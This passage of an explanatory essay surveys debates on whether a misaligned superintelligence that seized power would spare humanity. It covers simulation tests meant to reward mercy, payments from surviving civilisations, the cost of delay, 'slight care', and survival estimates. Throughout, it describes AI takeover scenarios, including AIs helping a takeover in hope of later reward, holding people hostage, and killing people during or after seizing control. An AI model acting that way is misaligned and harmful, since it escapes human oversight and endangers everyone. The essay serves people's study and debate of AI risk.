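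The reply refutes the most extreme version of Soares's objection, but one successful branch in ten billion would still be very few. If each surviving branch spent a millionth of its wealth on rescues, each lost world would get one part in 10¹⁶ of a branch's wealth, far less than the trillionth that Greenblatt thinks might be needed to keep people only as uploads.

Soares also thinks the survivors would have better uses for their wealth. If they wanted more happy people, they could create them at home without giving an AI any paperclips. He suspects that one large universe full of people is more than twice as good as two small ones, just as two friends have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. Matolcsi found this baffling. He would give up resources because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and new people elsewhere wouldn't make up for their deaths.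 He added that people who warn parents that their children will die should also tell them if they would rather not spend a billionth of the future's resources on saving those children.

A commenter pointed out that people today can't bind their rich descendants to such a plan, any more than a child can make his adult self spend all his money on comics. Matolcsi answered that a child who promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult fortune on action figures would probably keep his word. That may be true over one lifetime, but a million years of safety could change what people think is worth spending money on.

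Greenblatt's more robust reply is that people might survive even if nearly all potential payers had better uses for their wealth, as long as a tiny fraction spent a reasonable amount. The payers don't have to be human either. He suggests mutual insurance, in which civilisations that survive building AI help those that don't. If one civilisation in a thousand survived, and each survivor spent a millionth of its resources, about a billionth of one civilisation's resources would be available for each one that failed. Even an AI that demanded a thousand times what it gave up would then spend a trillionth of its resources on its makers.

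Soares worries that insurance between civilisations would work badly because those like ours would nearly all fail together, and more careful ones would no more insure us than a non-smoker would choose to share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker. Greenblatt answers that a civilisation could join before it knew how careful it was. That gives a civilisation a reason to join while it is still unsure, but once it had survived, it would have to honour a bargain it no longer needed.

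Someone willing to pay for human survival might face competing offers. An AI in another failed branch might want staples and offer to make paperclips in exchange for having the Earth turned into staples. Anyone trying to save humanity would have to beat the best such offer and also cover what the AI would lose by leaving the Earth alone.

### Tests in simulations

The simulation argument has a precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr Evil, safe in a base on the Moon, is about to destroy the Earth when philosophers there tell him that they have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concludes, with some discomfort, that Dr Evil should surrender.

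In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using a similar idea on AIs. Matolcsi's version relies mainly on rewards. Humans who had succeeded would run many simulations of societies about to build a superintelligence. The simulations would be convincing enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over. When a misaligned AI took over one of these worlds, the simulators would watch what it did. To pass, the AI would have to prevent anyone from building a rival but otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.

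| | The AI is in a test | The AI is in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| **Spares people** | Gets 10 real planets | Gives up one planet |
| **Doesn't spare them** | Gets at most a server to run on | Keeps everything |

If these were the only stakes, an AI that wanted as many planets as possible should spare people if it thought the chance of being in a test was more than one in 11. The AI has to change its code before it becomes clever enough to find out whether the world is real. If it later discovers that it was never in a test, it will already have made itself unable to harm people.

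Here is an illustration with a much smaller chance. Let c be the share of its potential resources that the AI would give up by sparing people in the real world, p the chance it gives to being in a test, and R the reward for passing, measured as a share of the same resources. Sparing people is worthwhile if

pR > (1 − p)c

If c is a billionth and p is one in a million, R must be more than about a thousandth. So an AI could be almost certain it wasn't in a test and still have reason to behave as if it were.

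A thousandth is a very large reward, though. Ord estimates that a year's delay would lose one part in five billion, which comes to three galaxies. On that scale, a billionth is about 15 galaxies and a thousandth is about 15 million. If the AI thought it was equally likely to be in a test or in the real world, any reward over 15 galaxies would be enough. The hope therefore depends heavily on how seriously the AI takes the possibility of a test.

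Matolcsi would raise p by running so many simulations that most AIs in this position were in one. Soares replies that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an AI that cared about the total number of paperclips. To such an AI, a million simulations with a prize of ten planets each would be worth the same as one with a prize of ten million. It would care about how much the successful humans gave in total and in what share of worlds they succeeded, so Soares's doubts about how many successful humans there are apply here too. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that reasons so carefully, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will. Splitting the reward among many simulations takes few extra resources and might sway a less sophisticated AI.

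Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks humanity's descendants would have a special reason to simulate this period of history, and that an AI could read his own post as evidence of what they would want. Turchin similarly advises future AIs to behave as though an invisible peer were always watching them. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes a broader test that would reward strong agents for protecting weak ones. But an AI would have to guess the test's rules, which makes it hard to know how to prepare, and one sceptic wondered whether it would have to preserve every rock in case rocks counted as agents.

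AIs could run simulations too. A commenter on Matolcsi's post imagined an AI that wiped out humanity and then simulated vast numbers of young AIs without rewarding mercy, so that any young AI would think it was more likely to be in one of those simulations than in a human test. If AIs win more often than humans, they would have more resources for this. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the prizes rather than the simulations. Some humans would happily give ten planets to save one, but an AI that valued all planets equally would lose by matching their offer.

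Soares once objected that the simulators would have to guess which AIs had really killed their makers, and might spend nearly everything on AIs that had never existed outside their simulations. He decided this objection was wrong while negotiating the terms of a bet that Matolcsi had offered him on the argument. Simulators could, for example, wait until a nearby species was about to launch a dangerous AI and use that AI as their sample. Soares still thinks the simulation is unnecessary, since aliens who could do that could show themselves and buy the species from its AI. But he conceded that the share of aliens who would act on such a bargain, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small.

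Even a sound argument might not change what a real AI does. In his 2007 blog post *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson listed ways his plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the possibility of a simulation, or its makers might have built it to assume its world was real. It might want only things that exist outside any simulation. It might also refuse on principle to let anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying because of the stakes.

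Matolcsi adds that the simulators might find an AI's goals so horrible that they wouldn't give it ten planets to pursue them. His plan also offers little protection during the takeover. He would subtract planets from the reward for each person killed, but an AI would give up a few planets for a better chance of winning the universe. He thinks it wouldn't drop a nuclear bomb on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might well bomb the United States.

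### Rewards for doing harm

The prospect of a distant reward that might lead an AI to spare people could also lead it to harm them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers AIs that want something like reward and might expect future AIs to take over. Such an AI could help with a takeover in the hope of being rewarded afterwards. Its reasoning would be much like the reasoning Matolcsi hopes a young AI will follow, except that it would expect its reward from the AIs that took over.

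Greenblatt thinks few parties would have any reason to harm a powerless group of humans for its own sake. He worries more that someone might use them as hostages. If kind aliens were known to pay for human lives, an AI could threaten to torture people unless the aliens paid more, and that could be worse for those people than extinction. Conservation groups face a milder version of this problem, since fishermen would start catching turtles on purpose if the groups paid too much for them.

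Soares argues that a good reasoner ignores threats, because giving in to one invites others. He makes this point against plans to frighten an AI with simulated punishments, but it also applies to an AI that takes humans hostage. If the AI expected the aliens to refuse, it would gain nothing by threatening people. The aliens would still have to distinguish a ransom from an ordinary purchase. Paying an AI to move its factories away from people would be a ransom only if the AI had built them near people to get paid. Since the aliens could never visit the AI, they would have to predict what it would have done if nobody had been willing to pay.

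## Whether a small motive would be enough, and estimates of survival

Kindness, curiosity and the prospect of getting something in return might each give a superintelligence only a weak reason to keep people alive. Christiano and Greenblatt think a weak reason could be enough, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them.

Christiano made this argument in 2023, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than that gain. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend more than that on things they hardly care about, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens or treating fictional characters well.

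Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about such small motives. He later accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they want, in precisely the right way. So he and Christiano disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to have the right sort of motive, and not much about how many resources it would have to spend.

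### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks the main drawback of keeping humans alive would be delay. An AI could build factories at full speed until it could make shelters, then move people into them and resume building. He expects this to delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth habitable would take longer, because the AI would have to do more of its building in space. In a reply to a reader of his essay, he put that delay at less than three years and probably less than one. He estimates that preserving the Earth would use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could ever reach, and that keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth.

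These fractions depend on how fast galaxies are passing out of reach as the universe expands. A spacecraft leaving today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and that distance shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about

3 × 1/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1/(5.5 billion)

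That is close to Ord's figure of one part in five billion. Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but a year's delay would still lose about the same fraction of them. The region within reach contains roughly 10²¹ stars, so by Ord's figure a year's delay would lose about 200 billion stars.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | One part in a trillion | 1 billion |
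| 1 month | One part in 60 billion | 17 billion |
| 1 year | One part in 5 billion | 200 billion |
| 5 years | One part in a billion | 1 trillion |

Greenblatt's figure for preserving the Earth is therefore right if he is right about the delay, since even a three-year delay would mean losing less than a billionth. His figure for uploads, a trillionth, is harder to believe. It allows a delay of less than two days, and an AI would have to scan about 50,000 brains a second to scan eight billion in that time. The AI might scan people without delaying its other work, but Greenblatt told a reader that the delays for uploads and for shelters seemed comparable. A respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal online poll from December 2025, equated a month's delay with one part in a trillion, which is about 17 times too low.

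Once the expansion was under way, keeping people around would take almost none of the AI's resources. Permanently giving them a whole star would be equivalent to delaying the expansion by less than a thousandth of a second.

### Slight care and slight preference

One reader objected that someone can care slightly about something and still spend nothing on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy to the people. A billionth of the reachable universe holds about a trillion stars, and the AI might have plenty of uses for them.

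Another reader made the point with computing. He allowed each person 100 times their own weight in matter to live on. He estimated that the best possible computer made from that matter could do as much computation in one second as all the world's computers could do in three billion years.

A third reader's example on Redwood Research's website shows how much depends on whether the AI measures losses as fractions or as totals. He imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars. He offered this as a case in which an AI would slow down to spare people. But each month of delay would lose it 17 billion stars, so it would wait only about 21 minutes.

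Greenblatt replied that he would call the apple case a slight preference. By slight care he means being willing to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He thinks people often have motives like this. Even people who mostly judge actions by their effect on total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or wipe out a planet of aliens for its materials if sparing them meant giving up so little. Someone with this kind of motive cares about what they do to beings who already exist, not only about how the universe's matter ends up arranged.

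This answers the objection, but it also makes slight care less likely. An AI could learn from human writing to prefer that people exist without learning to set aside a share of the universe for them. The reader who gave the peach example thought that fixed shares suited humans but not AIs trained by reward. Greenblatt replied that an advanced AI wouldn't necessarily value everything in proportion to its quantity. It is reasonable to be unsure about this, but his reply is a much weaker claim than that most AIs would care in the way he describes.

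Soares has another reason to doubt that people would survive just because keeping them took few resources. In the discussion below his essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that an AI willing to use a billionth of its resources on people might find something it liked better that it could do with the same resources, such as making an improved version of them. Christiano replies that anyone trying to help people would notice that they objected to this.

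People would also have to compete with the AI's other minor concerns. An AI can spend a billionth of its resources on each of at most a billion things, so if it had ten billion equally weak concerns, at most a tenth of them could get that much.

Another participant in that discussion expected kindness towards existing beings to disappear once an AI had thought about it for long enough, because the AI might see no reason to favour minds that happened to exist over better ones it could create. A third said that he would spend a large part of his own money to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Christiano doubts that humans would lose 99% of their kindness to existing beings, however long they reflected. Even if they did, a species that began by devoting a millionth of its resources to weaker beings would still devote a hundred-millionth, which is more than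 enough to preserve a planet.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the hope that an AI would spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They think this hope is probably an illusion. In their view, an AI that learned all human values but gave them little weight might treat people well once it had satisfied its stronger wants, but an AI that learned only some of those values might spend just as much on something that nobody would want.

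### When slight care would fail

Greenblatt accepts that an AI could care slightly about people and still let them die. One reason is impatience. If an AI values things less the longer it has to wait for them, delay costs it more than the lost galaxies. Let r be the rate at which it discounts the future each year, and t the length of the delay in years. For small values, the delay costs it about this share of everything it could gain:

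(r + 1/(5 billion)) × t

If the AI discounted the future by 1% a year, a month's delay would reduce the future's value to it by about 0.08%, 50 million times the reduction from the loss of galaxies alone. For the month's delay to reduce that value by less than a billionth, the AI would have to discount the future by less than about one part in 80 million a year.

Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over in the first place. A takeover takes time, so they would gain less from it and be more willing to accept a deal from humans. That is true of very impatient AIs, but a more patient AI could still find a takeover worthwhile and then be unwilling to accept a delay for humans' sake. An AI with a discount rate of 0.01% a year would lose only about 0.05% of a takeover's value by spending five years on it. A month's delay afterwards would lose it about eight millionths of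 that value, thousands of times more than it would give up if it cared only slightly about humans.

Competition between AIs could have a similar effect. Suppose several AIs are racing to claim space and their industries double every month. An AI that paused for a month would end up half the size of a rival that didn't, even though if they all paused for a month, they would lose only one part in 60 billion. They would do better to agree to wait, but Greenblatt acknowledges that they might be unable to coordinate.

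An AI with a small motive to keep humans around might also never act on it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities. If a company earned $100 billion a year and gave a billionth of it to some cause, it would have $100 to spend, and deciding how to spend it would cost more than that. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely for an AI with a vast industry, which could easily assign a copy of itself to the job.

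An AI could also lose a small motive over time. Suppose it reviewed its plans 1,000 times while it expanded, and each time had a 1% chance of dropping the part that protected people. The protection would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about one in 23,000, of lasting through every review. This is mainly a problem for an AI that makes decisions somewhat at random, and a superintelligence would probably be more consistent. It could also make the protection hard to undo.

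If tiny motives matter, then tiny motives to do something else with the Earth matter too. The reader with the peaches suggested that an AI might want to make the planet beautiful, cure cancer or fill the planet with law-abiding inhabitants, by methods that killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that counts nearly all animals equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Even an AI that cared equally about people, whales and chimpanzees might find it much harder to protect all of them than to put eight billion humans in shelters.

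Greenblatt points out that an AI could do almost anything it liked with the Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else while giving up little. This argument holds if the AI wants the planet, but not if it wants something from the people. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of concern for the weak wouldn't also have a trillionth of cruelty, or of pleasure in exercising power. He thought he might prefer a misaligned AI to kill everyone rather than find out what would result from all its desires combined.

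Christiano replied that an AI could easily want things for people that they would hate. He objected only to the argument that it would kill them out of indifference. Greenblatt thinks a wish to kill people is unlikely, because an AI that examined its own goals would probably not endorse one so specific. But neither has shown that good small motives would usually outweigh bad ones.

### Deaths during the takeover

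Slight care for people would help them most after an AI had already taken power. Before then, the AI has far more to lose by sparing them. Suppose killing most people would raise its chance of seizing power from 90% to 91%. That one percentage point is worth 1% of everything the AI could gain, whereas preserving the Earth afterwards would mean giving up only a billionth. The AI would therefore have to care about people ten million times more to hold back than to preserve the Earth.

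In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano ranks war between AIs as the most likely cause of human deaths, and he expects conflict to kill more people than indifference. A head start of a few days hardly affects the total resources the AIs can collect, but it could give one of them a much larger share. An AI fighting for its future might therefore seize the land and energy that people depend on, even if it would have been willing to leave them alone in peacetime.

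The next most likely cause on his list is an AI too weak to win safely. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat, or find that it couldn't stop them from fighting back without killing them. He ranks AIs whose particular preferences conflict with human survival after that, such as an AI that wants to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks death from sheer indifference is possible but less likely than any of these.

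Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly get too far ahead for others to fight it. If he is right, people have less to fear from war between AIs, but their survival depends more on what that one AI wants.

Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. Failed attempts could also kill many, and if there were many rogue AIs in different situations, one of them would be more likely to gain from mass death. But an AI that killed people early would lose human allies and provoke a stronger response. One that could build power slowly might do better to avoid violence, and once it was secure it would have little to gain from killing.

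Greenblatt also found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Readers of the Redwood Research essay objected that coup leaders want people to rule over. Greenblatt answered that a dictator who lives off mineral wealth needs very few of his citizens. Another reader pointed out that even this dictator has to sell his minerals abroad, and massacres can lead to sanctions. An AI with its own factories wouldn't need customers, so the history of coups is weak evidence about what it would do.

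One reader feared that an AI with just enough robots to rebuild might start a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of the world's people. That would still be up to two billion deaths, and the survivors would depend on whoever controlled the robots.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Any estimate of how many people would survive an AI takeover is a judgement, because nobody has observed one. Greenblatt's estimate has the advantage of showing most of his reasoning, though he called the write-up low-effort notes and was sorry that a forum promoted it. All his figures assume that a takeover has happened. He first estimates the chance that the AI's industrial expansion would kill people.

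| Step | Greenblatt's figure |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a small motive to spare people | 85% |
| That motive is not enough | 20% of those cases |
| The AI has a small motive and it is enough | 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 70% |
| The same, after allowing for AIs with a large motive | 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72% |
| The same, after allowing for AIs that don't want to expand fast | About 75% |
| Expansion kills a large fraction of people | About 25%, including 15% for extinction |

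A large motive is one that would make the AI spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of this, and that it would overcome most of the reasons slight care might fail, so he lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%. He doesn't derive the 15% for extinction from anything else.

He then adds the other causes. He gives a 4% chance that the AI causes extinction because it actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He gives another 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction, if expansion doesn't. The three figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, many of them during the takeover. The share of people who die, on average, is therefore

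25% + (0.75 × 35%) ≈ 51%

The result depends mostly on the initial estimate of an 85% chance that an AI would have such a motive. The reader who proposed trading lives against stars thought the chance of any such motive, including the hope of payment from aliens, was at most 10–15%. If 15% replaced 85% and everything else stayed the same, the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people would be about 87%. If 50% replaced it, the chance would be about 58%.

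Greenblatt later gave separate figures for where the motive might come from. He put the chance that an AI itself cared enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people at about 35%. He put the chance that outside payers would give it enough reason at about 75%. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 84%

That is almost exactly his original figure, but it is probably too high. The 75% assumes that the AI is open to such bargains and that nobody offers it more to do something else. If both were true only half the time, the total would fall to about 59%. Greenblatt also agreed with a reader that the two chances are linked, because both depend on how common kindness is among intelligent beings. If kindness is rare, AIs are less likely to have it and distant civilisations are less likely to offer such bargains.

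Greenblatt himself raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. Earlier, in the discussion of Soares's essay, he had lowered his estimate of the chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to about a third, and then to about 20%. Even someone who has thought about this as much as Greenblatt can evidently change his estimate by a factor of two or more without learning any new facts about superintelligence.

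### Other estimates

Many published figures combine the chance that an AI takes over with the chance that people die if it does. Christiano's 2023 estimates let us separate the two. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. This implies a 50% chance that most humans would die if an AI took over, which matches what he told Soares. He gave a further 9% chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive kind of war, soon after powerful AI arrived. He warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next.

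Levin's 2026 estimate is much gloomier about what follows a takeover. He expects very few takeovers to end with about half of humanity dead, and draws an analogy with plane crashes. Among crashes that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around half the people on board. He argues that armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths while they work, but that deaths can rise very quickly once these systems fail.

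| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| A superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| It kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

These figures include the possibility that no takeover happens. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That figure fits if the top two rows, which add up to 37%, cover every takeover, and if about half of humanity dies on average in the middle row:

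(29 + 4)/37 ≈ 89%

On this reading, he gives no weight to a takeover that kills hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last row, the 89% would fall to about 70%. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI might prefer a bloodless takeover, so this assumption accounts for a good part of the difference between them.

Levin also doubts that a misaligned AI would calculate how many galaxies it stood to lose. He says that when today's models defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating or malicious persona. A superintelligence in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so harmed its own plans. This is a fair objection to Greenblatt's estimate, which relies on the AI recognizing that sparing people would take few of its resources. The objection also applies to predictions that an AI would kill people for a trivial gain, since they assume the AI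 would calculate just as carefully.

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares was a little less definite in his exchange with Christiano. He said he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence that people would end up dead, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. He was setting aside the possibility that distant aliens would buy copies of people.

Surveys offer little help. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 12 people estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, would cause mass deaths. Their median answer was 15%. The median for people losing control without mass deaths was also 15%, though even fewer people answered that question. Taken at face value, these medians imply that about half of all takeovers would involve mass deaths, which is close to Christiano's view. But answers from a handful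 of volunteers on one forum can't establish what experts think, let alone what an AI would do.

The poll is more useful as evidence of how people use words. Of the 21 people who answered a question about the meaning of "doom", about 80% didn't count a loss of control as doom if people went on living, though others do. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of the book, puts the chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" at 2.6%. That figure combines both outcomes, so it doesn't show how many people the reviewer expects to survive a takeover.

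Christiano thinks a 50% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone is practically as alarming as a 95% chance. Greenblatt likewise says the exact figure shouldn't change what most people do about AI. His estimate is among the more hopeful, but it still amounts to about four billion deaths on average if a takeover happens.
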